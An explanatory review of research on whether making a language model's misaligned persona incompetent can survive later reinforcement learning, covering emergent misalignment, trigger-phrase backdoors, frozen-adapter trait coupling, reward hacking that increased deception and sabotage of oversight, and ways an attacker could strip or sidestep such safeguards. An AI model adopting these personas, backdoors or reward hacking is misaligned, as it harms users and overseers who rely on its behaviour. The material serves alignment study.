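# Can Weakening a Language Model's Harmful Personas Survive Later Reinforcement Learning?

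## What does it mean to weaken a harmful persona, and what would count as survival?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to continue books, code, news stories and forum threads, and the result is called a base model. During post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights until the assistant's replies read the way they want.

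A persona is a character that a language model can enact, with its own recognisable traits, values and manner. Much of the pretraining text is by people or about them, so a model needs some representation of people to predict it well. If a story has Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the model can't continue it sensibly without tracking what each of them knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that pretraining teaches a model a great many characters and that post-training works mostly by selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and it shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give that reply to that request.

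### Emergent misalignment

A misaligned persona is one that pursues harmful or unintended ends, and models can develop one by accident. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables. The retrained model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

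Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) first found it with computer code, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes, and it then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before the training. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same solutions did not cause comparable misalignment. This fits the persona account well, because someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

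Evidence also comes from inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate directions, or features. One of these features is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and its activity rose in every misaligned model the team examined. Adding the feature to the healthy model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's researchers also needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment.

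The persona account has gaps. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning can also degrade the representations a model uses to tell characters apart, which is a problem for any safeguard that has to recognise one particular character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping the fine-tuning early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the narrow task, though with reckless medical advice the misalignment could not be separated from the task performance. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

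### The proposal and two objections

Fiction has few good role models for AI systems, and training data includes characters such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Alignment pretraining is meant to change that mix. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and found that the mix shifted the models' later behaviour. A commenter on the forum post about this work, *Alignment Pretraining* (Cam, Puria and colleagues, 21 December 2025), suggested that developers might also use pretraining to entangle misalignment with incompetence, so deeply that hardly anyone could elicit malice without also causing a collapse in ability. Reinforcement learning that strengthened the misaligned persona would then also make the model less capable.

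A reply raised two doubts. The first was that if the villainous persona is stupid only because the training text contained no AIs that were evil geniuses, a user could supply that missing combination by asking the model to prepare the answer and then play a genius villain. The second was that a large amount of reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training that developers apply after pretraining, might undermine the link between the persona and its lack of ability when combined with fine-tuning on annotated solutions. Checking the first doubt takes only a prompt, but settling the second requires running the training, because it concerns what happens over a long period of RL.

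Training a model on documents about a character can link the character's traits, so that later training on one trait also brings out another. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Training a model on the documents changed its behaviour very little. The researchers then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that used the rubber-duck style but never mentioned friendship, and the model began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three invented characters and two models, the trait left out of the fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions that tested for it. It appeared in at most 10% when the fine-tuning instead taught a similar trait that the documents did not describe, such as an interest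 in chemistry for a character obsessed with quantum mechanics.

So the commenter's mechanism is at least plausible. But a model can already discourage friendships, and the two things Hahm and colleagues linked were both propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as models' tendencies to exhibit particular behaviours, while capabilities are what a model can do. The proposal needs malice, a propensity, to cause the loss of a capability. A model that has learned to act incompetent whenever it acts maliciously has acquired another propensity, and it may still have all its capabilities.

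### How later training changes a model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies both the request and the desired reply, and training raises the probability of that reply. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, or it can leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual adapter has two thin matrices per layer. The first reduces the layer's internal state from, for example, 4,096 numbers to 16, and the second expands it back to 4,096. The result is added to the layer's ordinary output. The two matrices have about 131,000 weights in total, compared with nearly 17 million in a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Because an adapter is separate, the developer or anyone else who has the files can freeze it, delete it, or add a gate that adjusts its contribution according to the text.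 *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses such a gate.

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. One common method, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of a chosen set of replies relative to a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. Hahm and colleagues applied it to the friendship-discouraging answers, and later training in the rubber-duck style no longer brought them out at all. This is a mild test, because the later training did not directly train the unlearned behaviour. Relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge or abilities through further training, is harder to prevent.

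In RL post-training, the model samples its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a simple rule, such as whether a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests, or another model trained to predict human preferences. According to *Do capabilities generalize across propensities*, a forum report on some small experiments, RL is now the main way labs teach models new capabilities.

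A widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the original work. The grader gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into relative scores, called advantages:

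$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on groups of eight answers with pass-or-fail rewards. If two answers in a group are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. To keep the steps small, a clip limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the group gives no push towards better answers.

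*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as the same kind of update with different data and weights. Supervised fine-tuning weights all its examples equally and takes them from outside the model, while GRPO uses the model's own samples and weights each one by how it compares with the rest of its group. GRPO therefore can't reward an ability that never appears in the samples. This gives the suppression of an ability some protection that it lacks against supervised fine-tuning on examples of that ability. The effects of RL can still spread beyond the tasks used in training. DeepSeek's model was trained with RL only on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, and it improved on every benchmark in the comparison, including the Chinese ones.

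Real post-training mixes supervised fine-tuning and RL. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with fine-tuning on thousands of example dialogues, then applies RL. It next selects good outputs, combines them with other data for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finishes with a second RL stage for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the weakening of a persona survived RL alone, it would still have to survive the supervised fine-tuning between the RL stages.

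### Four routes to weakness

Coupling, the commenter's approach, means training a model so that one trait or loss changes whenever another does. Here the aim is to make the model incompetent whenever it adopts the misaligned persona. Developers could try this by training on documents about incompetent villains or on bad answers in the villain's voice. One method uses a frozen adapter.

A self-destructing model instead ties harmful fine-tuning to damage to the model itself. Harmful fine-tuning is further training intended to make a model comply with harmful requests. The developer prepares the weights so that this training can go ahead but also ruins the model's general ability, which leaves the attacker with a model that complies but is of little use.

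Other developers try to make the loss of a dangerous ability hard to reverse. They train the model to unlearn the ability, then train it against simulated attacks so that later attempts to restore the ability progress slowly. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands changes to the weights.

The remaining route, gradient routing, starts earlier. The developer chooses which weights each training example can update. If everything the model learns from harmful material is stored in one known part of the network, the developer can delete (ablate) that part afterwards.

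These routes leave different things in the weights. Suppression blocks the use of an ability but leaves it in place, while removal takes out what the ability depends on. A thought experiment that Marks and colleagues use to make a point about deception also helps explain this difference. Suppose a model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to enact a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. But the network still contains everything Alice knows, and a small change to when the model switches would make that knowledge available again.

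A stupid villain is in Bob's position. The villain runs on the same weights as the Assistant, which has to stay good at programming, planning and explaining, so coupling can hardly do more than suppress those general skills in the villain. Removal is a realistic aim only for abilities the Assistant can do without, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. A low test score doesn't show that a capability is absent, because it may just mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The distinction matters for RL because many developers think post-training mainly elicits abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, RL finds and strengthens latent abilities, including suppressed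 ones. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but small models in another seemed to acquire skill at chess puzzles from scratch.

### Three tests of survival

Whether weakness "survives" depends on who is doing the later training and what they reward.

The mildest test is ordinary RL on tasks. A developer trains the weakened model on mathematics, programming or office work with a sound grader, then deliberately brings out the misaligned persona and measures how capable it is. The coupling between misalignment and incompetence may even help preserve itself, because if misaligned answers are also incompetent, they score below their group's average and GRPO makes them rarer. But the Assistant's new skills are stored in weights that the misaligned persona shares, so that persona may become more capable without ever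 appearing in a training sample.

A second test uses RL with a flawed reward that favours misbehaviour. This can happen by accident, because graders have loopholes that models learn to exploit, which is known as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned and sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. But an incompetent persona could have earned that reward as easily as a clever one. A more telling experiment would reward misbehaviour that takes skill, such as cheating a test suite while appearing to solve the problem. Any answer that was both dishonest and competent would then score above its group's average, and each update would slightly weaken the link between misbehaviour and incompetence. On real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues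 found that reward hacking of this kind increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

The hardest test is deliberate harmful training by someone who holds the weights. This attacker chooses the data, reward and learning rate, can remove an adapter, and can restart from the original weights after every failure. They may also be able to avoid the misaligned persona altogether. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere, while the other models complied with harmful requests without showing this broad misalignment. An attacker who wants a weapon design would surely prefer a compliant assistant to one with a misaligned persona, so a penalty on that persona might never take effect.

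Results from one of these tests do not automatically carry over to the others. A defence that a determined attacker can remove in an afternoon could still be useful to a company that never releases its weights and only worries about its own training going wrong. A defence that survives a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning has not been shown to survive the much longer RL run that a developer might apply in good faith.

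All of the tests need a baseline. Suppose a weakened model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly, and 60% after a round of RL. It may have recovered an ability it still had, or RL may have taught it the subject from scratch. To tell which, researchers need to give the same RL to a comparable model that never had the ability. If that model also reaches 60%, the weakening worked as well as never teaching the ability. If it reaches only 25%, most of the weakened model's recovery came from something left in its weights. The speed of improvement is also informative, because two models can reach the same score after very different amounts of training.

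Hahm and colleagues had such a control. They gave the rubber-duck fine-tuning to a model that had not been trained on the documents about Ducky, and it showed no hostility to friendship, so the documents must have caused the hostility. This control is easy to set up for invented characters and facts, because no existing model has been trained on them. For real knowledge, researchers have to pretrain a second model on filtered text, which is expensive. General competence has no clean control, because a model that never learned to reason would be a poor stand-in for one that reasons well in every character except the harmful one.

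## Can a model be made competent in one persona and incompetent in another?

Coupling requires a competent Assistant and an incompetent harmful persona in the same set of weights. The difficulty depends on how readily skills transfer between personas. If every persona can use whatever the Assistant learns, the developer has to block that transfer and keep it blocked through all later training. The developer has much less to do if skills tend to stay with the persona that learned them.

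People who use language models to imitate survey respondents or students already want characters who know less than the model, but have trouble getting them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things to suit a persona, so they imitate less knowledgeable users poorly. Models that have only been pretrained can at least reproduce some of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of real people.

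*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's knowledge still affects its answers when it plays such a persona. The researchers chose 178 obscure but real items, such as the supplement psyllium husk, and invented a counterpart with a similar-looking name for each ("Psyllyer humb"). The model then played a person who knew little about the subject, and the prompt stated that this person had never heard of the item. When asked directly, the persona never claimed to know a real item, in 96 questions on each of two models. But when the persona rated items from 1 to 7, real items with favourable documented facts scored 0.32 points above their invented counterparts, averaged over five models. Real household chemicals with unfavourable documented facts scored 0.57 points below theirs. Familiarity with a name alone would hardly have lowered a rating,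 so the model's knowledge of the hazards probably affected the ratings.

The gaps are small, and the invented names didn't match the real ones perfectly. But a persona's claim that it doesn't know something seems to be poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A villain persona that fails an exam might still use what the exam tested when it decides what to do.

Prompts that ask for more competence also have little effect. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), an expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A developer who wants a persona to be truly incompetent will need to train the model.

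### Skills learned in one style

All of this concerns knowledge that models had before anyone gave them a persona. One researcher studied skills that a model learns while behaving in a particular way, and reported the work on an online forum.

The experiments grew out of a method called inoculation prompting. Developers instruct the model during training to show an unwanted trait, such as cheating on tests, and leave the instruction out when they deploy it. They hope that the trait will appear only with the instruction, while the useful skills carry over without it. If the skills also appeared only with the instruction, inoculation would fail, but that result would be useful to someone who wants a harmful persona to be incompetent.

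The researcher used three tasks that the models could do badly or not at all beforehand:

- In chess puzzles from the website Lichess, the model saw a position and the opponent's move and had to find the best continuation.
- A lookup task gave the model two tables, one from symbols to numbers and one from numbers to colours. For each pair of symbols, the model had to find both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour of the result. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction and the tables changed every time, so the model had to learn the procedure from examples.
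- The last task had 1,429 questions about events in 2024. All of them came after the end of Llama 3.1-8B's training data, and about half came after the end of gpt-oss-120b's.

Each training run combined two tasks and gave them opposite styles. The model might learn table lookup with answers in bold and the news questions with answers in plain text. Other runs contrasted hedged answers with confident ones, or step-by-step reasoning with a bare answer. The researcher then asked for each task in the style that the model had not practised on it, and calculated a performance gap. A gap of 0 means that the model does equally well in both styles, and a gap of 1 means that it can't do the task at all in the unpractised one. A formula with those endpoints is

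$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{swapped}}}{A_{\text{trained}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A model that scores 80% in the trained style and 60% in the other has a gap of 0.25.

With gpt-oss-120b, skill at table lookup and the news questions transferred almost completely between bold and plain text, and between hedged and confident answers. The performance gap between styles was slightly larger on table lookup, which needs a small calculation. But when the model had learned the news questions with written reasoning, it struggled to answer them without it, and this gap grew steadily during training. The model had apparently come to rely on the text it wrote first, even though recalling a fact shouldn't require reasoning.

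Chess skill transferred much less, even between styles unrelated to chess. For most of the run, the model improved in both styles, but its improvement in the unpractised style was slower or intermittent. After about 5,000 steps, its play in the unpractised style got worse.

This is the best sign so far that a hard skill can stay partly tied to a style of speaking, but the evidence is weak. The models often drifted from the style the prompt requested, and the researcher discarded results once fewer than half the answers complied. On chess, that left almost no data for the reasoning comparison and only about 1,000 steps for the comparison of bold and plain text, so the late decline must come from the comparison of hedged and confident answers. Chess answers were also longer than the others, so the difference may be due to length rather than difficulty. All the training was supervised fine-tuning,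 with no RL.

The models sometimes drifted by attaching a style to the task and ignoring the instruction. If incompetence behaved like that, a model that learned to fail at mathematics while playing a villain might also fail at mathematics in other personas, or might remain competent at everything else while playing the villain.

There is some evidence from RL. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token. They later trained the model on mixed good and bad behaviour in that mode, then tested it outside the mode. After supervised training on harmful advice, the model misbehaved in 17% of tests unlike its training data, compared with 41% for a comparable model that had never seen the documents. In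 the RL version, where the useful trait was skill at following instructions, the skill carried over to ordinary use while misalignment fell. The quarantine mode therefore contained the tendency to misbehave more than the skill, which is the opposite of what making a harmful persona incompetent would require. Prompts that resembled the training prompts also increased misbehaviour even without the token, and the good results did not reliably appear in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models.

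A new skill can be confined to one part of a model if that part learns it separately. *Inoculation Adapters* describes a test in which the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. They first trained an adapter on the cipher alone and froze it. They kept it attached while training a second adapter on the French data, then removed the first. The second adapter learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples started to teach it.

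Here the frozen adapter already supplied the unwanted skill, so there was little pressure during training for other weights to learn it. This works for a skill the model doesn't have yet, but general competence is already spread through the base weights, so deleting an adapter won't remove it.

### How competent are misaligned models?

Perhaps misalignment already brings some incompetence with it, and developers would only have to strengthen the link. The evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't.

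Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned some copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on incorrect advice and others on answers that GPT-5 had written in the role of an openly evil assistant. Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU accuracy across subjects but produced almost no broad malice. Training on the evil assistant's answers produced far more malice and left MMLU accuracy nearly unchanged. A developer can therefore damage a model's knowledge and character separately.

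In the largest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then tested science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. Averaged over the datasets, five models improved slightly, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 percentage points, Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 and Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7. Ministral was also the most misaligned of the eight, but Gemma was only moderately misaligned, so it is hard to see a general rule linking misalignment to lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five that improved, scarcely became misaligned, so its scores are little evidence that misalignment leaves competence intact.

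Coherence suffered more, with the share of coherent answers falling by between 11 and 27 points in six of the eight models. This drop doesn't by itself show that the harmful persona had become less competent, because harmless fine-tuning can also lower coherence. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Qwen3-235B's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 51.2 out of 100 after training on insecure code, and to 45.6 after training on secure code. Insecure code did more damage to GPT-4.1, which scored 80.1 after training on it and 95.5 after training on secure code.

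Exams are a flawed way to judge a persona's competence, because a misaligned model may not be enacting its villain persona when it answers a multiple-choice biology question. To find out what the villain can do, researchers need tasks with answers that are both recognisably villainous and checkable.

Another of Su and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. They trained models to become evil only when a trigger phrase appeared, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 harmless ones without it. They then gave the models malicious requests worded to suit the evil character. With the trigger, Llama gave usable harmful instructions for 89% of requests and Qwen for 95%. Without it, they refused 95% and 97% of requests, respectively. The models were clearly still capable in the evil persona, although another language model judged whether the instructions were concrete and usable, and nobody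 tried them out.

### Characters that blur together

A persona-dependent deficit also requires the network to keep its personas distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested how well models do this after harmful fine-tuning. Each model answered 30 questions about moral values in the role of each of 100 different people, answering every question ten times per role. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code.

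The characters also became less consistent. Four models' scores for the stability of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Insecure code made it worse and more often caused jumps of two or more points on the scale, while secure code mostly caused jumps of one.

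The researchers estimated how many independent directions Qwen3-235B used to represent 1,000 characters. At the final layer, the misaligned model used 10.5% fewer directions than the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged across all layers, the difference was only half a point. None of the four models showed a detectable drop on MMLU.

This is the opposite of what coupling requires, because the knowledge stays while the boundaries between characters weaken. If the network no longer distinguishes the villain from the Assistant, a deficit that depends on recognising the villain could disappear or spread to the Assistant, and nobody has tested which would happen.

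There is also more than one kind of harmful persona to recognise. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of narrow harmful data, some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems.

### Training underneath a frozen adapter

An independent researcher has developed a more direct way to attach a new trait to a persona, so that one trait (the trigger) makes another (the payload) appear. The method freezes an adapter and trains the base model beneath it, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

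1. Train an adapter that makes the model show the trigger trait. In the first experiment the trigger was writing in capitals, and the adapter learned from the model's own answers to neutral prompts, converted to capitals.
2. Collect about a thousand neutral prompts and prepare two answers to each. The clean answer is the model's usual one. The payload answer comes from the same model under a system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, which tells it that it loves owls.
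3. Freeze the adapter and train the base model on alternating batches. With the adapter on, the base learns to give the payload answers. With the adapter off, it learns to give the clean ones.
4. Remove the adapter. The base now behaves normally.

The alternating batches amount to a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y_{\text{payload}} \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x)\big]$$

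Here $\theta$ stands for the base weights, $\Delta$ for the frozen adapter's contribution, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. Training changes only $\theta$. The first term falls when the base with the adapter gives payload answers, and the second falls when the base alone gives clean answers. To make both terms small, training must change the base in a way that affects its answers when $\Delta$ is present but has almost no effect otherwise.

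As a simplified example of how such a change could work, suppose the adapter shifts the network's internal state $h$ by a vector $v$. During training, the base could develop a unit that computes $\max(0, w \cdot h - b)$, where $w$ is a direction and $b$ is a threshold. Suppose $w \cdot h$ normally stays below 2, the adapter adds 5 to it, and $b$ is 4. The unit is then inactive without the adapter and active with it, and its output can push the model towards owls. The unit responds only to $w \cdot h$, so once the adapter is gone, anything else that moves the state far enough in the direction $w$ will also activate it.

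The capitals experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researcher tried five ways of bringing back the capitals state:

- beginning the model's reply with text in capitals
- adding a steering vector, the average difference in internal activity between capitals and normal text
- showing the model six examples
- training a new adapter
- asking for capitals in the system prompt

All of them except the system prompt strongly brought out the love of owls. The researcher suspects that a model writing in capitals on request is still the ordinary Assistant following an instruction. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code caused little misalignment when the user had asked for it.

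The researcher next tested emergent misalignment by training an adapter on risky financial advice, using it to install the owl preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then removing the adapter. New adapters trained on the same financial data made the model name the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. New adapters trained on two other sets of harmful advice did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, and these results varied more. The preference must have attached at least partly to something the three kinds of misalignment share, because the installation had used only financial advice.

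That is impressive for such a short procedure, but about 36% and 26% of the answers on the two new datasets did not show the payload. If the payload were incompetence, the villain would still be competent in those answers, and RL that rewarded skilled misbehaviour could reinforce them.

### When the trigger would not fire

Harmful training may also miss the trigger state altogether. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions when they trained a small adapter, and to 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data.

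They also measured the cosine between the change in the network's internal state and the direction of the misaligned persona. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when the state moves away from the persona. The smallest adapter scored +0.17 and full fine-tuning scored −0.10. In the simplified example above, full fine-tuning would move the state away from the threshold, so the unit would stay inactive and the model could learn to write insecure code without triggering the penalty.

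This partly suits the proposal, since a model that only writes insecure code is less worrying than one that has become generally malicious, but it doesn't help against someone who wants the insecure code. The pattern also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers. A developer who tests a coupling with adapters would therefore also have to test it with full fine-tuning, on several kinds of harmful data.

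Drake and Eberstadt also report a more troubling result. When they steered a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions had no such effect. In this case, at least, the model could become broadly harmful without moving along the direction that researchers had associated with harm. A coupling that relied on that direction alone could miss such a model. The experiments covered one family of models.

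### The method in reverse

The frozen adapter can also weaken an existing link. The researcher who ran the owl experiments tried this on emergent misalignment, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of five rounds began with a new adapter trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher froze the adapter and trained the base on neutral prompts, with the adapter on in some batches and off in others. In both cases, the model wrote its own answers, and training pulled its token probabilities towards those of the original model. The batches with the adapter on taught the base to cancel the adapter's broader effects, while the other batches preserved the base's normal behaviour.

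New harmful adapters then had less effect outside their own subject:

| Data for the new adapter | Broad misalignment, before → after | Harmful answers within the subject, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial advice | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports advice | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more on all three datasets, including the two that the procedure had never used. Harmful answers on the dataset's own subject fell only for medicine. The models still learned to give dangerous financial and sports advice, but they generalised less from it.

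A developer may prefer this to making the misaligned persona incompetent, since it makes that persona less likely to appear. But if the developer combines the two methods, the first could undermine the second. If harmful training no longer brings out the misaligned persona, it no longer brings out the incompetence attached to that persona either, so a model that gives harmful advice within one subject keeps its full ability.

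Someone might also be able to undo a coupling with the same steps as the reverse method. They would train an adapter that brings out the incompetent villain, freeze it, and teach the base to answer just as well with the adapter on as with it off. They wouldn't need a separate competent model, because the Assistant in the same weights could be the teacher. The experiments don't include this attack.

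### From owls to incompetence

No one has yet reported using the frozen-adapter method to install incompetence. A favourite animal is easy to install because the model already has the concept of an owl, and the preference takes one word to express and doesn't interfere with other behaviour. Incompetence has to cover programming, planning, persuasion and any other task the villain persona might attempt, including tasks absent from the training data.

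The obvious way to try this would be to replace the owl answers with wrong ones. The base would learn to make mistakes in mathematics with the adapter on, and to solve the same problems correctly with it off. But the model might only learn to work out the right answer and then write a different one. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Lee and colleagues' personas denied any knowledge of a product but still rated it according to the facts. A good test would include subjects left out of the training, and problems where the villain has to use an intermediate result without stating it.

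The chess and reasoning experiments suggest a deeper deficit. A model that had learned to answer through written reasoning did worse when it had to answer at once. A villain trained to skip its reasoning, or to reason badly, might fail because it had not worked out the correct answer, so it would have none to hide. It would probably recover as soon as something made it reason properly again. Whether RL would do that depends on whether the villain sometimes succeeds, because a reward can only reinforce behavior that occurs.

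Training on bad advice is one of the standard ways to cause emergent misalignment, so incompetence can already lead to malice in some models. Strengthening that connection might make the problem worse, and a model that began to make honest mistakes could drift towards the villain persona. A commenter on the owl experiments asked whether the method could make one trait bring out another without the reverse also happening. The clean batches don't guarantee such a one-way link, because they train the model to behave normally only when the adapter is off and its answers are good.

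The experiment would also need a harmless comparison, such as a new adapter trained on polite customer-service dialogues, which should leave the model fully competent. If it doesn't, the deficit may be tied to the presence of any adapter, and a company's routine fine-tuning would trigger it. *Inoculation Adapters* gives some reason to worry about this. It found that training with a frozen adapter that carried an unrelated trait taught the model less of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, although a random adapter had almost no effect.

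The owl preference was followed only by short supervised training on data unrelated to animals, so nothing in that training pushed against it. RL on difficult tasks would push directly against the villain's incompetence whenever the villain appeared in the samples. None of these experiments included a later RL stage.

### The clever villain

The first objection to the original proposal was that a user could ask the model to prepare an answer and then deliver it as a brilliant villain.

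Models play villains badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models act out 800 fictional characters and scored how well each performance fitted the character's traits. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, which could lower their scores. The researchers attribute the weakness to safety training, which discourages the traits a villain needs. But no part of the score depended on solving a problem, so these findings give no reason to expect a model playing a villain to be bad at chemistry.

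The transfer experiments support the objection. Easy skills carried over almost completely between styles unrelated to the task, and a villainous tone is mostly a style. Chess leaves some room for doubt, since a hard skill might not transfer to the villain's voice. But the user can avoid this problem by having the Assistant solve the puzzle first, so that the villain only has to repeat the solution. A model that couldn't copy text from earlier in the conversation would be very unusual.

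If the coupling were made with a frozen adapter, the user's request would succeed for a different reason. A system prompt asking for capitals did not bring out the owl preference, so a prompt asking for a villain might not bring out the incompetence. The model would then still be the Assistant, playing a villain with its full abilities. But six examples or the opening words of a reply were enough to activate the owl preference, so a user who pasted in pages of villainous dialogue might get a less intelligent villain than one who just asked for a clever one.

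The objection nearly defeats the approach if the developer is worried about users with harmful requests, because the Assistant can do the work as long as it doesn't refuse. The user's trick matters less for a persona that emerges during the developer's own training. That persona comes from changes to the weights, and the owl coupling worked best when the change was made that way.

Even then, the villain might use the same trick. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so a misaligned model could reason in the Assistant's usual voice and turn malicious only at the end. A deficit that begins with the final answer would come too late, so it would have to affect the reasoning as well, even though that text may not yet look villainous.

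## How does a self-destructing model work?

Self-destruction is a defence in which harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability. Training's changes to the weights trigger it, whatever the model is writing, so it doesn't depend on recognising a harmful persona in the output.

### Blocking a task without collapse

The name comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to let developers publish a model's weights while making one harmful task so hard to learn that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Despite the name, the model keeps working at everything else.

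The training procedure has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the copy does badly on the harmful task even after this fine-tuning, while the original still does well on a task the developer wants to keep. After 50,000 rounds, ordinary fine-tuning that starts from the adjusted weights should get stuck on the harmful task.

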